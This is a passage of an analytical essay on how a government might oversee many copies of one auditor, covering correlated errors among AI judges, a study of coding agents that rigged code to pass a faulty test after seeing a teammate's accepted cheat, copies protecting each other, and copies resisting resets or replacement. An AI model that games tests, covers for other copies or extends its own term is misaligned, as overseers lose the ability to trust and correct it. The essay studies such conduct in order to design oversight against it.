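$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

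This is essentially the correction that survey statisticians use for members of one household. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches but can't exceed 1/*r*. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the limits on what dependent sources can tell us tend to be remarkably low.

| Correlation between errors | 10 reviewers count as | 1,000 reviewers count as |
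|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody has measured *r* for copies of a person, but psychologists have asked the same person a question more than once. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses 1.2 million guesses from competitions at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy a little, but the average of even an unlimited number of them would be only about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people.

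Two guesses by the same person correlated at more than 0.8 if the person entered them together, and at about 0.5 if they entered them several weeks apart. Copies that had spent years apart might therefore be slightly better reviewers than fresh ones, although drifting apart also makes them harder to trust.

Answers from language models share even more of their error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 small and medium-sized models on questions that called for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only 1.10 independent ones. Errors from different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 answers were worth 1.65. When copies of a model discussed their answers for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed.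 A minister who saw 1,000 copies of the auditor debate a case and agree could easily mistake that for a thorough review.

Unanimous verdicts can also mislead. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges counted as 3.51 independent judges, even though their errors correlated at only 0.206.

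Different people share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three AI models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If human auditors' errors are correlated to the same degree as human forecasters', hiring 1,000 auditors would give the government about 3 to 10 independent opinions, which is still several times as many as it would get from copies.

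The government would gain most from the first outsider. If the copies' errors correlate at 0.9, 1,000 copies count as 1.1 independent reviewers, and adding one equally good outsider with unrelated errors raises the total to 2.1. But one outsider would make almost no difference in a majority vote among 1,001 reviewers, so the government should give the outsider a separate power to block the decision.

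The formula applies to reviewers who judge the same question. If a thousand copies each read a different set of accounts, they do a thousand times as much work as one copy, but they will tend to miss the same kind of fraud in every set.

### Would the copies cooperate?

Copies that make the same mistakes might still report each other's misconduct, depending partly on what the auditor cares about. If the auditor mainly cares about a cause, such as preventing dangerous AI projects, all the copies want the same outcome and have little reason to compete. If the auditor mainly cares about their own comfort and survival, each copy wants those things for itself. An extra year of running for one copy then doesn't benefit the others, and may leave them with less time. A government that seeks out an unselfish auditor could therefore get copies that are more united, and so less likely to report each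 other, than a selfish auditor's copies would be.

Even selfish copies might protect each other, because each can guess what the others will do. Suppose two copies have taken bribes and each knows about the other. If both keep quiet, each runs for another ten subjective years. If only one reports the other, the informer gets twelve years and the other gets none. If both report, each gets two. Whatever the other copy does, a copy gets two more years by reporting than by keeping quiet.

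But a copy may reason that the other has the same mind and will probably make the same choice. If it thinks the chance of this is *p*, keeping quiet gives 10*p* years on average and reporting gives 2*p* + 12(1 − *p*), so keeping quiet is better when *p* is above 60%. For two copies just started from the same saved state, *p* would be well above 60%, but it might not be after decades of different experiences.

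Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one copy's silence doesn't cause the other's. The question here is whether the auditor would find it convincing. Keeping the copies apart might not prevent this kind of cooperation, because it doesn't require them to communicate.

The government could test whether the copies protect each other before giving them any authority. It could show a copy convincing evidence that another copy had taken a bribe and see whether it reported the crime, then repeat the trial with a stranger as the culprit. If the copies reported 90% of strangers and 40% of copies (invented figures again), they should not investigate each other. A wary copy might recognise the test, as it might any staged trial.

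### Cheating that spreads

Misconduct can also spread without any agreement. The largest study of this, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, meaning that Vaid fixed the design and predictions before collecting the data. The agents used six commercial models, but 16,129 of them ran GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the study is about copies of a single system.

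Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to rig their code to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

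Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. They may have learned how to cheat from the record, as well as taking it as permission. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

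Vaid also tested whether the habit of cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. When the new problem came up in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is encouraging for a government that restarts its copies from a saved state, as long as it is careful about what the old copies leave for the new ones to read.

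In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when those networks moved on to a second problem, so the spread could stop.

The study shows that thousands of copies of a system that looks honest by itself can start breaking a rule after seeing one violation succeed. A tester who examined each copy alone would miss this. We can't infer from the study how often copies of a person would do the same. The agents were not imitating anybody, and all the tasks were programming problems that no honest agent could fully complete. Cheating on them hurt nobody. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Being told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was also enough to make many agents cheat without an example.

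The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A copied auditor might behave the same way, particularly one who had spent thirty years refusing to cut corners with colleagues. But the auditor might always have worked among honest colleagues and never had to refuse. The government could find out how the copies would behave by testing them in groups as well as alone.

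Less evidence comes from real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misconduct spreading through a group of working agents. How strongly it spread is unclear, and there is no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report it.

### Posts for the auditor's copies

The government can let the lineage hold many posts of the same kind, but it should never let the lineage hold two posts that are supposed to check each other. Limiting the lineage's share of government jobs would not be enough, because a lineage with 1% of the posts could be nearly impossible to stop if they included the inspector, the judge who hears appeals against the inspector and the engineer who can switch both of them off.

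For the auditor, that might mean:

| Post | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Reading accounts and drafting findings | Copies |
| Ordering a halt of one day | Copies, once they have passed the trials for it |
| Extending a halt | Human officials |
| Hearing appeals | Human judges, with no copies on their staff |
| Investigating complaints against copies | People, perhaps helped by copies of somebody else |
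| Advising the minister on how the copies are doing | People outside the lineage |
| Running the computers and keeping the saved state | People outside the lineage |
| Judging projects to build the copies' replacements | People with no copies advising them |

Advisory posts are easy to overlook. A minister who can't follow a 900-page finding will be tempted to ask a copy to explain it. The explanation will probably be clear and helpful, but it will have the same blind spots as the finding.

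Copies of a different person could do some of the checking, and unlike human officials they could keep up with the auditor's copies. Their errors would probably be less like the auditor's than those of additional auditor copies. But both groups would have an interest in staying switched on, so neither should control the computers that run them.

The government wanted copies because it couldn't find enough qualified people, so it has to use human reviewers sparingly. At the earlier illustrative rate, the copies would make a million important decisions in the year. If each decision took one person a day to review, and reviewers worked 220 days a year, reviewing them all would take about 4,500 people. If only one decision in a hundred were a halt that somebody wanted to extend, 45 people could review those.

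Those 45 reviewers might soon start approving everything, since most of what they read would be correct. Their supervisor could slip in some findings with deliberate errors and count how many they caught. If the reviewers caught very few, the copies would in practice be deciding how long each halt lasted.

The government also needs to know where else copies of the auditor are working. A company under inspection would pay a great deal for one, because it could show the copy doctored accounts and keep revising them until the copy noticed nothing. All 1,000 inspectors would then probably miss the same fraud.

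## Setting limits on lifetime, numbers and authority

The government can limit how long each copy runs, how many copies there are, what they may do and whom they answer to. Every limit prevents the copies from doing some of the work they were meant to do, and several would be just as useful to a dictator.

### Replacing copies before they change

Shulman proposed a defence against value drift in which each copy works for a short time and then stops, and a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces it. The copies agree to this beforehand. No copy runs long enough for its values to drift far, and the thousandth copy starts with the same motives as the first.

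Suppose each copy of the auditor serves 30 subjective days. At 100 times human speed that takes 7.2 hours, so each post needs about 1,217 resets a year, and the 1,000 posts together need about 1.2 million. A fresh copy remembers nothing of its predecessor's cases. The last column of the table assumes it needs five subjective days to read the files, an invented figure.

| Subjective term | Calendar time at 100 times human speed | Resets per post per year | Share of term spent catching up |
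|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 days | 2.4 hours | 3,650 | 50% |
| 30 days | 7.2 hours | 1,217 | 17% |
| 1 year | 3.7 days | 100 | 1.4% |
| 10 years | 5 weeks | 10 | 0.1% |

Hanson doubts that the government could easily restore a copy's values while keeping what it has learned, because a large mind may not store its values separately from everything else.

Forgetting also makes the copies easier to deceive. A company that finds a way to deceive a fresh copy can use the same trick seven hours later on its successor, which has never seen it.

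Notes from one copy to the next would help with both problems, but they can carry drift forward. Let *x*ₙ be how far the *n*th copy in a post has moved from the auditor's original views by the end of its term. If its notes pass on a share *k* of that distance, and each copy moves a further distance *d* by itself, then

$$x_{n+1}=k\,x_n+d$$

If every copy moves in the same direction, the distance settles at *d*/(1 − *k*), where *d* is the drift in one term and *k* is the fraction of the change that the notes pass on. With 30-day terms, the post ends up with two months' worth of drift if the notes pass on half of the change, ten months' worth if they pass on 90%, and a little over eight years' worth if they pass on 99%. If the notes were completely persuasive, the post would drift for the full century as though nobody had reset it.

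The notes should therefore record facts, such as "the director gave two different dates for the fire", and leave out verdicts, such as "this company lies". A copy could still choose its facts unfairly. To catch this, testers can give the same old cases to copies that have read the notes and to copies that haven't. If the two groups disagree with each other more often than the copies that haven't read the notes disagree among themselves, the notes are changing the copies' judgement.

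Thirty days seems too short for an auditor, because a large audit takes months. Surveys suggest that adults' values change little in a year, so a term of one subjective year would avoid most of the forgetting and still prevent a century of drift. But a time limit can't remove a fault that the auditor had when copied, or stop the auditor from giving in to temptation on the first day.

### Human contact and shelter

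Running the copies more slowly lets people correct them sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of people needed. If each copy talked with a person for only one hour every subjective month, 100,000 person-years of work would require 1.2 million hours of conversation, or about 680 people working full-time for a year. Ten copies at 10 times human speed would need as many hours as one copy at 100 times, because they live through the same number of months. The government can reduce the total only by having the copies do less work. For 1,000 person-years, seven people would be enough.

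So the number of people available to talk to the copies should determine the number of copies. Some of those people should be engineers and owners from companies that the copies have halted. If the conversations stop working, the copies will revise their findings less and less often after talking to people. Fewer revisions could also mean that the findings have improved, so outside auditors would need to redo a few of the findings to tell which is happening.

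Wei Dai suggested protecting copied people from the outside world altogether. As brain emulations, they would live with other people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, where nothing too strange would happen and nobody powerful could manipulate them. An AI would ultimately serve the values this group arrived at. Running the group would probably take too much computing at first, so the AI would begin by learning from ordinary people and stop relying on them if they became corrupted.

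Shah objected that people in a situation often judge it better than sheltered people reasoning about it from afar. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people until he let someone do it to him. Dai, like Christiano, replied that sheltered people could choose such experiences for themselves when they were ready, and Shah then withdrew the claim about trusting real people more.

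Dai's reply works less well for an inspector, who has to deal with companies that are trying to deceive them now. Another participant pointed out that sheltered people have the same weaknesses as anyone else once they leave the shelter. Shelter would suit a reviewer better. The government could keep ten copies at human speed in a simulation of the auditor's old office, with colleagues who had also agreed to be copied. It could send these sheltered copies a sample of the working copies' findings with the companies' names removed. If the sheltered copies began rejecting the kind of finding they had accepted in January, the working copies would probably have changed. If people who had visited the sites kept overruling the sheltered copies, Shah's original worry would be justified in this case.

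### Inspectors from different lineages

Copies of one auditor share too many errors to inspect each other well, so someone else has to inspect them. Shulman describes how this might work between two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different person. They agree to restrict dangerous technology and enforce the treaty with teams that include copies of both people. An open-source program protects each team from tampering, and every member can check what the team sees and hears and can raise the alarm alone. The teams' messages are public, and short enough to leave little room for hidden codes. The teams also return regularly to a saved state, so neither country has to worry that the inspectors will leak its secrets.

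The government could pair each copy of the auditor with a copy of someone chosen by the auditor's critics, perhaps an engineer whom the laboratories nominate. Suppose each would report a particular abuse 60% of the time. If they decide independently, at least one of them reports it 84% of the time, whereas two copies of the auditor might do hardly better than one. False alarms would increase as well, from 5% to nearly 10% if each member raises one in 20 innocent cases. (All these rates are invented.)

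An inspector that won't remember a company's secrets can safely see all of them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes a digital inspector that gets full access to a private computer, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memory of the inspection. But a company can't appeal effectively against a one-word verdict if the inspector no longer remembers the reasons for it. It would be better to seal the inspector's final state and let a court open it if the company appeals. Hanson also expects archived copies to help courts establish what somebody knew and intended.

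Either side might build a secret loyalty into the inspector it supplies. For treaties, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less expert side design the enforcer and the more expert side check it, since the experts are harder to fool. Here, that probably means the ministry's critics should design the tests for both lineages and specialists should look for tricks. If the pairs almost never disagree, even about planted cases that should divide them, the second lineage isn't adding much.

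### Does accountability restrain people with power?

Brazil's anti-corruption programme audited how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. Using a model, they estimated that most of the reduction came from officials' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This is discouraging for a government that hopes to restrain copies through audits, because copies have little to fear from prosecution.

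Experiments elsewhere also suggest that audits help somewhat. Benjamin Olken found that Indonesian villages lost less money from road projects when they knew they would be audited. In Puerto Rico, Gustavo Bobonis and colleagues found that audits published before an election reduced corruption for a while, but there was no lasting difference in later audits.

A study of auditors themselves is more encouraging. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers stopped some plants from choosing and paying their auditors, and had other people recheck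 some of the readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then polluted less.

Duflo and colleagues got this improvement by changing whom the auditors had to please, not by looking for more honest auditors. If a ministry decides which copies keep running, it has similar power over them to what the plants had over their auditors. The government should therefore assign cases at random, and nobody with an interest in the findings should choose which copies keep running.

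A veto can help too. In the money-dividing experiment by Pang and colleagues, people whose partners could veto the division became more generous over the 20 rounds. But people who had already held power, especially those who had lied to get it, were more inclined to lie to get it again. Using a veto also hurts whoever uses it, so a government that had come to depend on its copies might tolerate a lot to avoid switching them off. Keeping enough human inspectors to handle the urgent cases would make the threat of a shutdown more believable.

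The government could also keep testing the copies after it appoints them. Hanson expects copied people to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality, which would make them especially loyal in unusual situations. Even the ambitious official behaves well when a test seems likely enough. Resets help because a copy that saw through one test won't remember it afterward. But a copy that expects tests may mistake a real emergency for a test.

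All these arrangements need someone to act on their findings. Tobore (2023), in *On power and its corrupting effects*, points out that every system of accountability ends with an authority whose ruling is final, so adding another inspector only moves the final authority up a level. Tobore also concludes that power can corrupt anybody. The mixed evidence in the review doesn't support a claim that strong, but the point about final authorities doesn't depend on that claim.

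### Who can extend the copies' term

The final authority over the copies should not be a copy, and preferably not a single person. Presidents who stayed past their term limits mostly did so by getting the rules changed, so no copy should advise anyone who can change the rules about copies.

Permission to run should also expire by itself, because officials often put off stopping something useful. Suppose the computers need a new signed permission every week from a court, a parliamentary committee and a trustee whom the auditor named before the copying. If any of them withholds it, the copies pause. If each has an independent 10% chance of coming under corrupt control, there is a 0.1% chance that all three do and keep a bad lineage running, but a 27% chance that at least one does and can stop a good lineage.

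Companies under inspection would try to buy such a pause. But a pause does limited harm if human inspectors carry on, and it is easier to undo than a lineage that nobody can stop. The bigger danger is that the signatures become a formality. The copies are in effect extending their own term if all three signatures arrive within minutes every week and nobody has asked a question for months.

### The same tools in a tyrant's hands

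Resets preserve whatever loyalties the saved state has. Shulman noted that a ruler could use resets to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with identical loyal copies, perhaps one for every other resident. These copies could protect a liberal constitution or maintain an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Hanson also expects copying to help strong central rulers, partly because they could fill positions of trust with short-lived copies.

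Human police officers sometimes change their minds about the people they serve. Suppose that each month 1% of the officers still willing to fire on a crowd become unwilling. After ten years, 70% of the force would refuse. If every officer is a copy and the ruler resets them all monthly, the share who would refuse never rises above 1%. Value drift gives people living under a tyrant a source of hope, and a government that learns to prevent it in auditors will also know how to prevent it in secret police.

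Bostrom and Shulman argue that several parts of society should jointly supervise and control any AI security force. This is sensible, but a ruler who has already captured the courts and parliament will control the joint supervisors too. The government can guard against this by never putting copies in posts that use force, so that a later ruler has no such system to take over.

The limits should also include a rule about refusals, because anyone who can reset a copy can keep asking until it says yes. A copy that refuses an order should be able to tell the court directly, and nobody should reset it until a judge has read its reasons. A public log of resets would help expose cheating. If a post has a one-year term and the log shows forty resets in an afternoon, someone is probably rewording an order to get the copy to accept it.

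### Does ending a copy wrong it?

If the copy is a language model, it is unclear whether it can be wronged, but Bostrom and Shulman tentatively think that a sufficiently accurate brain emulation would be conscious. If it is, the question is how bad it would be for the emulation to lose part of its life.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a conscious AI person called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made five months before the accident. She has lost those months and will have to retake her knitting course, which seems closer to amnesia than to death. If the last backup had been from when she was five, the loss would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel suggests that death may be a matter of degree.

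On this view, a copy of the auditor that ends after 30 days loses very little, while one that ends after 100 years loses nearly two-thirds of its life. But shorter terms mean more endings, and the copies in each post lose a total of 100 subjective years either way. Nobody knows which of three assumptions about the harm is right. If the harm is proportional to the time lost, the length of the term makes no difference. If losing ten years is more than ten times as bad as losing one, shorter terms do less harm. If every ending is a death and all deaths are equally bad, 30-day terms are more than 1,200 times worse than letting one copy run for the century.

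Hanson expects copied people to think of a short-lived copy's end as something they choose not to remember. But competition favours people who don't mind ending, so their agreement would be poor evidence that ending a copy is harmless.

The auditor's consent matters, but it isn't enough to justify the arrangement. Bostrom and Shulman say that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it. They add that consent is not a reliable safeguard, because developers can engineer an AI to consent or copy one unusually compliant person into an exploited underclass. The auditor also consents before finding out what being a copy is like. During the trials, testers should ask each copy on its first day and its last whether it still accepts the arrangement. If 99% accept on the first day and only 60% on the last, the government shouldn't rely on the auditor's initial consent.

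Storing the copies would avoid much of the problem. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so retired copies could run slowly on very little computing. Even under the original plan with 30-day terms, 1.2 million retired copies running at a thousandth of human speed would need only about 1.2% as much computing as the working copies, not counting storage. Each would experience less than nine hours a year. The government could also pause them, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early AIs so that people can compensate them later. But a future tyrant might want to wake a large store of experienced inspectors, so no single body should be able to restart them.

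Resets also complicate blame. Schwitzgebel's restored Shriya could argue that she isn't guilty of a crime committed after her backup was made, since a duplicate started from the same backup in March wouldn't be guilty of it either. A commenter replied that people could then commit crimes and escape punishment by restoring themselves. For the auditor's lineage, it is probably best to take away the post instead of punishing the successor. But if one copy promises to protect an informant's identity, its successors should keep that promise even though none of them remembers making it, so promises should be recorded in the notes.

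### Terms for the auditor

The government should start with far fewer copies than it planned. These terms assume the auditor has passed the background search and the trials. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Matter | Term |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 100 working copies and ten sheltered ones, all on a public register |
| Speed | 10 times human speed for reading, and human speed for conversations and decisions about halts |
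| Length of service | One subjective year, or a little over five calendar weeks, then a reset to the original saved state |
| Notes | Facts and promises only, open to human reviewers |
| Human contact | One hour every subjective month with somebody outside the lineage |
| Authority | Drafting findings, and one-day halts that lapse unless a human official extends them |
| Forbidden posts | Anything involving force, appeals, the copies' own computers or projects to replace them |
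| Inspection | A copy from a second lineage present at every halt, and staged temptations throughout the year |
| Renewal | Weekly permission from the court, the committee and the trustee, and a new vote in parliament after one calendar year |
| Retirement | Storage, which only the three bodies together can reopen |

The copies would do up to 1,000 person-years of work, a hundredth of what the government wanted. At the earlier rate, that means about 10,000 important decisions, and 45 human reviewers could read every one.

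Some findings should pause the copies until people understand the cause. Suppose testers give 200 old cases a month to copies with and without notes, and fresh copies normally disagree on about 2% of them. Ten or more disagreements would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so ten should trigger a pause. The copies should also pause if the human reviewers miss more than half of the errors planted in their files, even if the copies are behaving well, because nobody is really supervising them. They should pause, too, if many copies say on their last day that they no longer accept the terms.

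Other findings should end the arrangement:

- A copy tries to lengthen its term, alter the saved state or influence who sits on the three bodies.
- A copy knowingly hides another copy's misconduct.
- The copies halt projects that might replace them more often than the faults in those projects justify.
- Officials run an unregistered copy, use a reset to erase a refusal or direct halts at the minister's opponents.

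One confirmed case of a copy seeking power or hiding misconduct is enough reason to stop all the copies, because the others started from the same mind and might well do the same in its position. The copies should also stop if officials break the limits they were supposed to enforce, even though the auditor may have done nothing wrong. The human inspectors, who will have kept working all year, can then take over the open cases.
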